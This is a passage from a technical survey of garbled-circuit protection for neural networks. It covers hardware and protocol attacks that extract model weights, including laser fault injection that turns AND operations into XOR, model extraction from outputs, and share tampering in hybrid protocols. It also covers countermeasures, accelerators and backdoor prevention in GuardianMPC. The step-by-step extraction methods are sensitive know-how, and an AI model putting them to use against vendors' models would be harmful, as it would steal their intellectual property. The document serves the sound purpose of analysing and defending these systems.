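Shen and Jin's attack is harder against HWGN2. The attacker would have to record the power use of the vendor's computer, and later that of the customer's device running the same garbled circuit. They would also have to divide the traces into gates without knowing the netlist. It is unclear whether the device even repeats the garbler's encryptions, since Hashemi and colleagues do not describe how it hashes labels. A vendor can avoid most of the risk from both attacks by garbling on a computer that nobody else can use or measure.

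## FaultyGarble: a client that disturbs the computation

A customer who holds a device can disturb it as well as measure it. For example, a laser pulse aimed at the right spot on a chip can flip a bit, and the incorrect result may reveal more than the correct one. This is called fault injection, and it has already worked on unprotected networks. In the HWGN2 preprint, Hashemi and colleagues cite an attack by Breier and others that extracted weights by disturbing the last hidden layer.

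Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues present what they call the first fault attack on garbled neural networks in *FaultyGarble* (2024). Two of the five researchers also worked on HWGN2. The attacker is a malicious customer who wants the vendor's weights. The customer knows the network's layout, chooses the inputs, sees the outputs as numbers and knows where on the chip the processor stores its current operation. The vendor follows the protocol.

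### Turning AND into XOR

The device runs the network on a MIPS processor, one layer after another. Before each operation, the processor puts that operation's six-bit code into a register. The code is 000110 for AND and 000111 for XOR, so flipping the last bit turns one into the other.

Suppose a weight in the last layer is 5, or 00000101 in binary, and the customer sets all inputs to zero. The processor multiplies using AND, and 00000101 AND 00000000 is zero. Any other weight would give the same result, so the customer can't learn the weight from the normal output. With the flipped bit, the processor computes 00000101 XOR 00000000, which equals the weight. The neuron's other products are still zero, so its output is 5.

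A weight in an earlier layer still has to pass through the rest of the network. If it is −3, the next ReLU would replace it with zero. The device computes ReLU as (1 − s) · x, where s is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. A second fault turns the subtraction into OR. Since 1 OR s is always 1, the −3 passes through unchanged. If the next weight is 2, the output is −6, and a customer who already knows the 2 can calculate the −3. The attack therefore starts at the last layer and works backwards.

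This works as described only if the neurons have no biases, which are constants added to their sums. With biases, an input of zeros would not keep the values inside the network at zero.

### The simulation and the laser test

Hashemi and colleagues simulated the attack on a network with five inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and ten outputs, but did not extract the whole network. They used a garbled MIPS processor from TinyGarble, the predecessor of TinyGarble2. In the last layer, they set a weight to 1 and its input to 0. The processor produced the label for 0 without the fault and the label for 1 with it. In the first hidden layer, they chose weights and inputs that gave a sum of −5, and the fault stopped ReLU from replacing this with zero.

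FaultyGarble then tested the first kind of fault on a real chip, a Kintex-7 FPGA running at 200 MHz. The researchers removed its fan and heat spreader and aimed a near-infrared laser at the back of the silicon. The laser flipped the intended bit every time, but the paper does not give the number of attempts. The test covered only the last layer. The change to ReLU is physically harder because the paper's codes for subtraction and OR differ in three bits.

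The conditions also made the attack easier, because the design sent out a signal that triggered the laser. A customer would have to time the pulse without that signal. Each pulse lasted 250 nanoseconds, or 50 clock cycles, but Hashemi and colleagues report that the next instruction ran correctly. They do not explain how such a long pulse changed only one instruction.

### Should this work on a garbled circuit?

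In an ordinary garbled circuit, the attack should fail. An evaluator that holds the labels A₁ and B₀ for an AND gate would normally open one encrypted row and find C₀. If a fault makes it XOR the two labels instead, it gets A₁ ⊕ B₀, which is neither C₀ nor C₁. The next gate cannot use this string, and a decoder that checks labels rejects it. A decoder that reads only the select bits would return the XOR of two select bits that the evaluator can already see.

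The customer could try this without a laser by copying the labels and rows to a laptop and combining them in any way they like. If the oblivious transfer is secure against a cheating receiver, the security proof rules out learning the weights from the evaluator's data by any calculation, faulty or not.

In the simulation, however, the faulty operation produced a valid label, so the device must have been able to compute valid labels for both the AND and the XOR of the same two bits. Hashemi and colleagues do not explain how. Perhaps the vendor supplies garbled material for every operation, and the unprotected code in the register selects which to use. If so, the weakness would come from letting the device choose the operation. The customer could make it run a different circuit from the one the vendor intended, and could probably do the same in software.

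This matters for the claim that the attack defeats protocols secure against malicious parties. Hashemi and colleagues argue that cut-and-choose does not help, since the customer can honestly check some of the vendor's copies and then disturb one of the others. Cut-and-choose indeed does nothing about a dishonest evaluator, but the garbling itself already limits how much the evaluator can cheat, if the device implements it properly.

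### What remains of HWGN2's claim

In the HWGN2 preprint, Hashemi and colleagues write that their approach "could show resiliency against fault injection". They refer the reader to a discussion and an appendix, but these deal with a malicious vendor and never mention faults. They leave the sentence out of their description of the attacker in the conference version.

Part of the claim is correct. A customer can flip bits in a wire label but cannot turn it into the label for a chosen value, because they don't know that label. *FaultyGarble* confirms this for the registers that hold data. Järvinen and colleagues took a similar view in their 2010 slides, which list fault injection as a threat to correctness and side channels as a threat to privacy. Their decoder rejects invalid labels, so a random fault would normally produce an error.

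The other part depends on hiding the program. Hashemi and colleagues say that private function evaluation would stop their attack, and cite HWGN2 as an example. A customer who does not know which operation is running cannot tell when to fire the laser. But HWGN2 appears to turn its garbled instructions into readable operation codes before they reach the arithmetic unit. Its instruction handler is also modified from the one in TinyGarble's MIPS processor, the design used in the simulation. If a customer could recognise an AND operation from a trace, hiding the program might not be enough. *FaultyGarble* includes no test of the attack on HWGN2.

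### Countermeasures

Hashemi and colleagues give no figures for the overhead of their countermeasures. They say private function evaluation has a "tremendous resource overhead". That description fits a processor whose gates are all garbled, but not HWGN2's one-instruction mode, which adds almost no logic.

FaultyGarble also suggests the MiniLEGO and TinyLEGO protocols, in which cryptographic commitments tie each gate's output to the gates before it, so a fault makes the later outputs invalid. These protocols require more computation and a lot of communication. GuardianMPC, a later system from the same group, builds on this family of protocols.

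Choosing operation codes that differ in more than one bit would take less hardware. The processor in the attack has nine operations. Six-bit codes can keep all nine at least two bits apart, seven-bit codes at least three, and eight-bit codes at least four. The chip could then treat any unused code as an error. However, an attacker who can flip three chosen bits, as the attack on ReLU requires, could still change one valid code into another if the two are only three bits apart.

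Random delays would make the laser harder to time, but Hashemi and colleagues leave this for future work. A customer could keep trying until a pulse hits the right operation, but each attempt would use up a garbled circuit from the vendor.

### Learning a network from its outputs

Even a perfect garbled circuit has to give the client the network's outputs, and enough outputs can reveal the network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) demonstrated this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. According to Hashemi and colleagues, the attack compares the outputs for inputs that differ only slightly to find points where a ReLU switches on or off.

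A tiny network that computes 4 · ReLU(2x − 6) outputs zero up to x = 3, after which its output rises by 8 for every step of 1. The customer can find the bend at 3 by trying inputs on either side of it, and then measure the slope of 8. These two numbers are enough to build a working copy, such as 2 · ReLU(4x − 12), which gives the same output for every input. In a larger network, each neuron adds its own bend, and the customer recovers the layers one after another.

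The table compares the queries this takes with those for *FaultyGarble*. The first column gives the number of inputs, the neurons in each hidden layer and the number of outputs:

| Network | Weights | Queries using outputs only | Queries with faults | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 100,480 | 200,832 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 25,120 | 50,208 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 210 | 610 |
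| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 620 | 1,820 |

Hashemi and colleagues calculated the numbers for *FaultyGarble* without attacking these four networks. They claim up to 30 times fewer queries, but their figures give between 24 and 312 times fewer. The fault counts also disagree, as the paper's formula gives 1,210 and 3,620 faults for the last two networks, about twice the numbers in its table. For HWGN2's largest test network, the formula would give about 35 million faults over 2.9 million queries.

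Garbling can't prevent extraction from outputs, but it lets the vendor count queries, since every inference needs new garbled material. If the vendor supplies enough for one image per minute, three million queries take 5.6 years, while 100,480 take 70 days. Hashemi and colleagues mention in the HWGN2 preprint that one-time memories could enforce such limits on an offline device, for example as part of a licence. The vendor can also give an attacker less information per query by returning only the most likely class instead of exact numbers.

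### Cheating in hybrid protocols

In hybrid protocols such as Gazelle and MiniONN, which garble only the activation functions, a malicious client can extract the weights with far fewer queries and without a laser. Between layers, the client holds a masked result and the server holds a random number, and these two shares add up to the real value.

Suppose an intermediate value is 40, with 27 on the server and 13 on the client. If the client claims that its share is 14, the protocol continues with 41. In the last layer, this changes the output by exactly the value of one weight. For earlier layers, the client has to keep ReLU from changing the values. It can add a large number to its share before the ReLU, to make sure the value is positive, and subtract the number afterwards. The client cannot shift a value on a garbled wire in this way.

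Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) introduced this attack in *Muse* and report that it needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack at the time that used only outputs. On the four networks in the table, it takes one query per weight, the same as *FaultyGarble*.

They also designed a protocol, MUSE, that prevents the attack. It assumes that the server follows the rules but that a client may do anything. Their reasoning is that a vendor usually runs one server and has a reputation to protect, while its many clients may be anonymous. MUSE therefore does not protect users against a malicious vendor.

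The main tool against a cheating client is an authenticated share. For each value t, the two parties share both t and αt, where α is a secret number the client does not know. If α is 7 and t is 5, αt is 35. A client that changes t to 6 would also have to change 35 to 42, which it can do only by guessing α. In practice, α comes from a very large range, so the client will almost certainly guess wrong and the server will notice the mismatch.

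*SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that MUSE requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as DELPHI, a similar protocol for honest-but-curious clients. Nearly 99% of MUSE's communication comes from the activation functions. The MUSE code is a research prototype, and its developers warn against using it in production.

SIMC, a protocol by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2021), is more efficient than MUSE. In MUSE, the garbled circuit for ReLU also multiplies values by α, which takes many gates. SIMC uses the garbled circuit only to select the right labels and does the multiplication outside it. With 128-bit labels and 40-bit numbers, this reduces the data for one ReLU, excluding the garbled gates, from 168 to 3.8 kilobytes by Xu and colleagues' formulas. They put the total reduction in communication for activation functions at 28 to 33 times, and the overall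 improvement at no less than fourfold.

SIMC 2.0 goes further by garbling only the test of whether a number is negative, which makes the garbled circuit about two-thirds smaller. The smaller circuit and faster homomorphic encryption for the linear layers together make complete networks run 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than with SIMC.

In SIMC 2.0, as in *FaultyGarble*, the client knows the network's layout. The weights stay on the server, so a fault in the client's device can only change the messages it sends, and the protocol is already designed to handle arbitrary messages. But the client still receives the correct outputs and can use them for the slower attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov.

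## Garbling hardware since 2023: chiplets, FPGAs and dedicated accelerators

A vendor that leaves the weights on its server, as in SIMC 2.0, has to stay online for every inference. Garbling the whole network lets the vendor do most of the work in advance, but it takes seconds of computing and up to several gigabytes of data per image. Newer hardware has made the computing much faster but has done less to reduce the data.

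### The memory bottleneck

*HAAC* (2022) presents a chip design for garbled circuits and a compiler that prepares programs for it. A garbled circuit has no branches, so the compiler can determine every memory access in advance and put the encrypted tables in the order the chip will need them. The chip then reads the tables as a continuous stream.

The design takes up 4.3 square millimetres of silicon. It is 589 times faster than software on a general-purpose processor with ordinary DDR4 memory, and 2,627 times faster with HBM2, a much faster type of memory. Since faster memory alone makes the chip about 4.5 times as fast, the DDR4 version must spend most of its time waiting for data. Caching the tables doesn't help, because each AND gate needs its own 32-byte table, which the chip uses only once.

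*HAAC* reports that garbled programs in software run 198,000 times slower on average than unprotected ones. With the accelerator, they would therefore still run roughly 340 times slower using DDR4 and 75 times slower using HBM2.

For a device in a customer's hands, the network connection is a tighter limit than memory bandwidth. If HWGN2's largest test network has 174 million AND gates, its garbled tables take up 5.6 GB. Memory that delivers 32 GB per second could supply them in 0.17 seconds, but a camera with a 100 Mbit/s connection would need more than seven minutes to download them from the vendor, and an accelerator in the camera cannot shorten that download.

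Smaller tables would help more. In 2025, cryptographers introduced garbling schemes that need about one bit of communication per gate. If XOR gates needed no communication, the same network would need about 22 MB. But these schemes use homomorphic operations, and the first papers did not establish how fast they would be in practice.

Garbling arithmetic directly can also save data. *ABLE* (Mo, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) deals with circuits that mix arithmetic and Boolean garbling. Arithmetic garbling is efficient for a neural network's additions and multiplications, and Boolean garbling suits its activation functions because it can express any operation, but the circuit has to convert numbers between the two forms at every layer.

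### Where a garbled processor loses time

Some of the overhead comes from work other than encryption. ARM2GC skips gates whose output does not depend on private data, but to find them it goes through the whole processor's circuit in every cycle. *RV2GC* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on nine programs. Only 1.0 to 4.2% of the running time went into gates that needed encryption, while 71.3 to 93.2% went into the evaluator's other work, such as going through the circuit and copying values.

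Their own system runs programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, and has a separate small circuit for each instruction. Both parties know the program, so they can pick the right circuit at each step and pass the wire labels to the next one. The largest circuit has 3,386 gates, about 2% as many as the complete garbled processor they compare it with if that processor has 256 bytes of memory, and 0.4% as many if it has 4,096 bytes. When a secret value decides between two branches, the program runs both, and a garbled selector keeps the right result.

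RV2GC ran the nine programs between 12.81 and 4,043 times faster than ARM2GC. Leaving out the unnecessary work cannot by itself explain the 4,043-fold speedup. If processing the encrypted gates took at least 1% of the original time, and that time did not change, removing all other work would make a program at most 100 times faster. RV2GC must therefore also process fewer encrypted gates in some programs, or process them faster.

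The system is software that assumes honest-but-curious parties and a public program. A public program reveals a neural network's layers, which HWGN2 was meant to hide. Feng and colleagues also use one free-XOR offset, Δ, for a whole session, so an attacker who could measure the garbler would get many more measurements of Δ than from a single small circuit.

### Garblet: both parties in one package

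If the connection between the parties is the bottleneck, a designer can put them next to each other. *Garblet* (Hashemi, Tajik and Ganji, 2025) uses chiplets, small chips combined in one package. The chiplets may come from different companies, and a malicious chiplet could read the data that passes between the others or sense their computation through shared hardware.

In Garblet, one chiplet garbles the circuit and another evaluates it. The design includes a hardware module for oblivious transfer and can split a circuit into parts that several chiplets process in parallel. Hashemi and colleagues built it on an AMD UltraScale+ module, which contains several FPGA chips, and report 0.0226 milliseconds for garbled AES.

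The 2010 prototype took 144 milliseconds, about 6,400 times as long as Garblet. The unprotected AES circuit of 2010 took 0.15 microseconds, so the prototype was about a million times slower than that circuit, while Garblet is about 150 times slower. This comparison favours Garblet because the earlier prototype used a low-cost FPGA and an unprotected circuit would also be faster on the newer chip.

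Much of the gain probably comes from the short distance between the two parties. Sending the 218 kilobytes of an AES circuit garbled with half-gates over a 2-gigabit-per-second link takes 0.87 milliseconds, nearly 40 times as long as Garblet's complete run. If Garblet sends a circuit of this size, its chiplets exchange almost 10 gigabytes per second.

If the rate per gate were the same as for AES, the network with 174 million AND gates would take about 0.6 seconds, without any download from the vendor. In their abstract, Hashemi and colleagues mention tests on "benchmark functions" but no neural network, and they give no resource figures. However, *AuthenTree* (2025), a proposal for checking the identity of chiplets, cites Garblet as an example of low implementation overhead.

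### A garbler within reach of a probe

Garblet avoids the download by putting the garbler, with the weights and Δ, on the customer's device. This gives up HWGN2's protection against Levi and Hazay's attack and lets a single probe reach both parties, which Shen and Jin's attack requires.

The malicious chiplet in Hashemi and colleagues' threat model could try this without a probe. An evaluating chiplet might measure the neighbouring garbling chiplet with a voltage sensor like the one Shen and Jin built, and it would also know the labels on its own wires. The abstract does not explain how Garblet protects the garbling chiplet.

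The known countermeasures would slow the chiplet down. Levi and Hazay estimate that masking the garbler's encryption would slow it by a factor of 2 to 10. If garbling determines the total time, the extrapolated 0.6 seconds would rise to between 1.2 and 6 seconds. The chiplet would also have to encrypt each gate's rows in a random order. Both measures can be added to existing hardware designs, and the protected network could still be fast enough for a camera that takes one picture a minute.

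A more radical solution is to hide the function from the garbling hardware. *Oblivious Garbling and its Applications* (Ashur, Hazay and Satish, 2026) describes a way to do this on untrusted hardware without a universal circuit. If the data on the garbling chiplet do not reveal the network, a trace of that chiplet cannot reveal it either, by the same argument that protects the evaluator. However, a customer who obtained both labels of every wire could still read the values inside the circuit, so a design would also have to prevent the customer from recovering both labels with a probe.

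Garbling hardware can be very small if it has little to garble. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) adds a garbling circuit to each chiplet so that the chiplet can prove its identity without revealing its secret signature. This increases the area by 3.05% on average across five RISC-V systems. With a 64-bit signature and a security parameter of 64, the garbled signature has only 4,096 bits, so this figure can't be used to estimate the overhead of garbling a neural network.

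Tashdid and colleagues write that the garbling mitigates side-channel attacks, but their description gives reason to doubt this. The chiplets draw random labels, and each time the system starts, it compares a hash of the garbled signature with a stored hash. New labels would change the hash every time, so the labels presumably stay the same. An attacker could then record the same secret values at every start and average out the noise.

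### GuardianMPC and the LEGO protocols

Garblet reduces the distance between the parties. GuardianMPC addresses cheating by the vendor. The LEGO protocols apply cut-and-choose to individual gates instead of whole circuits. The garbler prepares many gates, the evaluator checks a random selection, and the parties connect the rest into the circuit. For large circuits, this takes less computation and communication than checking whole copies of the circuit.

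The parties have to join gates that the garbler made independently, a step called soldering. Suppose one gate's output wire has the labels C₀ for 0 and C₁ = C₀ ⊕ Δ for 1, and the next gate's input wire has the labels D₀ and D₁ = D₀ ⊕ Δ. The garbler sends S = C₀ ⊕ D₀, and the evaluator XORs S with the label it holds. With four-bit labels, let C₀ be 1010, D₀ 0110 and Δ 1001, so S is 1100. An evaluator that holds C₁, which is 0011, gets 1111. This is D₁, so the next gate receives a 1 without the evaluator learning the bit.

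A dishonest garbler could send the wrong S and change the value. To prevent this, the garbler has to commit to all labels beforehand. The commitments hide the labels from the evaluator and prevent the garbler from changing them later. TinyLEGO, a variant of LEGO, uses commitments that let the garbler open the XOR of two labels without opening either label.

Hashemi and colleagues combined TinyLEGO with the garbled MIPS processor from HWGN2. The vendor garbles the network's program as in HWGN2, but also prepares several garbled copies of the processor. The user checks some copies, and the parties build the final processor from the rest. Checking a copy does not reveal the network's layout, because the processor is the same for every network.

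Hashemi and colleagues write that the opened copies "are revealed entirely". This is inconsistent with soldering with free-XOR, which requires the same Δ in all copies, so an opened copy would give the user the Δ of the processor that runs the network. A safe version must reveal only one label per wire, even during a check.

### What moves offline

The vendor can prepare the gates offline, before anyone requests an inference, because this step does not require the user's input or, in this variant of TinyLEGO, the circuit. In their measurements, Hashemi and colleagues count the checking, the building of the final processor and the evaluation as online work. The user's device was an Artix-7 FPGA and the garbler was a server with a 16-core Xeon processor, connected over a local network with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds.

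| Network | Evaluation compared with TinyLEGO | Complete online phase |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 13.44 times faster | slower than TinyLEGO |
| Digits, one hidden layer of 128 neurons | 12.41 times faster | 6% slower than MiniONN |
| Colour photographs, seven-layer convolutional network | 6.17 times faster | slower than TinyLEGO and MiniONN |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 6.52 times faster | 1.46 times faster than TinyGarble2 |

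GuardianMPC's abstract attributes the 13.44-fold speedup to the online phase, but it applies only to evaluation. On the same network, GuardianMPC's complete online phase takes longer than TinyLEGO's, so checking and building must take up most of the time, and speeding up the FPGA further would achieve little.

GuardianMPC's online phase takes 21.3 times as long as an unprotected FPGA for the convolutional network and 21.4 times as long for LeNet-5. For the large digit network, the factor is 149 for TinyLEGO and higher for GuardianMPC. The two lower factors may partly reflect a slow unprotected baseline. If TinyGarble2 needed 291 seconds for LeNet, as in the HWGN2 tests, then GuardianMPC needed about 200 seconds and the unprotected FPGA more than nine, which is a long time to recognise one digit even for a small processor.

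GuardianMPC can also train a network on private data, using a desktop computer instead of the FPGA. For 15 rounds of training, the online phase took 875 seconds, against 4,239.7 seconds for the earlier system SecureML. But preparation took 1.26 times as long as SecureML's, and the total time was 1.25 times as long. Even allowing for rounding, these figures mean that GuardianMPC took at least 15 hours longer overall, although it saved just under an hour online.

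It is also unclear where the device keeps its garbled instructions. Hashemi and colleagues name communication as the main drawback of LEGO, and GuardianMPC stores all the instructions on the user's side to reduce the number of exchanges. But HWGN2's full-program version for the large digit network would not fit on the Artix-7 model used here, and they do not explain how they reduced the hardware or whether they used other memory.

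### Backdoors and side channels

GuardianMPC's stated purpose is to prevent backdoors. A network with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. Hashemi and colleagues treat a vendor who inserts a backdoor as a malicious party in the cryptographic sense, since both make the device compute something the user did not agree to.

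The commitments prevent the vendor from swapping its weights after the two parties have agreed on a network, and the checks detect an incorrectly garbled processor. But if the weights contained a backdoor from the start, the vendor can garble them honestly and pass every check. Hiding the network also makes it harder for the user to look for the backdoor.

Hashemi and colleagues write that garbling provides hardware security, by which they mean that an insider who can see the design cannot easily understand or change the network's logic. They make no specific claim about power or electromagnetic leakage and report no measurements of it.

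HWGN2's leakage tests are only indirect evidence for GuardianMPC. The newer device adds memory, a scheduler and lookup tables "for the efficient decoding of garbled values". If these tables turn labels back into ordinary bits before the final output, a probe could measure the bits. The garbler would also be a better target than in a simple garbled circuit, because it prepares extra gates for the checks and uses the same Δ in all of them. But as in HWGN2, the vendor keeps the garbler where the customer cannot measure it.

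### Transformers

The networks in these tests are tiny by current standards. Language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or parts of words). Llama-7B, now a fairly small language model, has about seven billion weights and needs at least one multiplication per weight for each token it produces.

ReDCrypt needed 5.5 GB for 2.9 million multiplications. At that rate, garbling Llama-7B would require about 13 TB per token, which would take more than a day to transfer at 1 Gbps.

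Researchers have therefore mostly used other methods for large networks, sometimes with garbling for a few operations. APINT, which *OptiPrime* (2026) cites, is an accelerator framework for private transformer inference based on garbled circuits. PUMA, which *EncFormer* (2026) cites, uses secret sharing to run Llama-7B in about five minutes per token. It divides the computation among three parties, and its security depends on them not pooling their shares.

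Two-party systems also exist for transformers. *CryptoGen* (2026) cites BumbleBee, a framework for large transformers, and *EncFormer* cites CipherGPT and SIGMA, which run GPT models. SIGMA uses function secret sharing, in which each party has a key that lets it compute its share of a function's result. A trusted third party often generates these keys. *KORD* (2026) combines a new protocol with hardware to speed up key generation without such a third party.

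Other systems reduce the amount of computation. *SecDTD* (2026) drops some tokens during inference, so later layers have less to process. *CryptoGen* stores encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them when the model produces the next token, whereas garbled tables cannot be reused this way.

*Silentflow* (2025) speeds up oblivious transfer with an FPGA and a trusted execution environment, a shielded area of a processor, so its security depends on that shielding. NYU Tandon, the engineering school where ABLE was developed, describes the most advanced cryptographic computing as thousands of times too slow for everyday use. It is leading a project, with money from a $3.8 million grant, to give researchers shared designs for faster chips.

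As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a leakage test of a transformer running under any of these protocols. Where the weights stay with the vendor, as in Gazelle, the test would target the vendor's server, because it handles the weights unencrypted.
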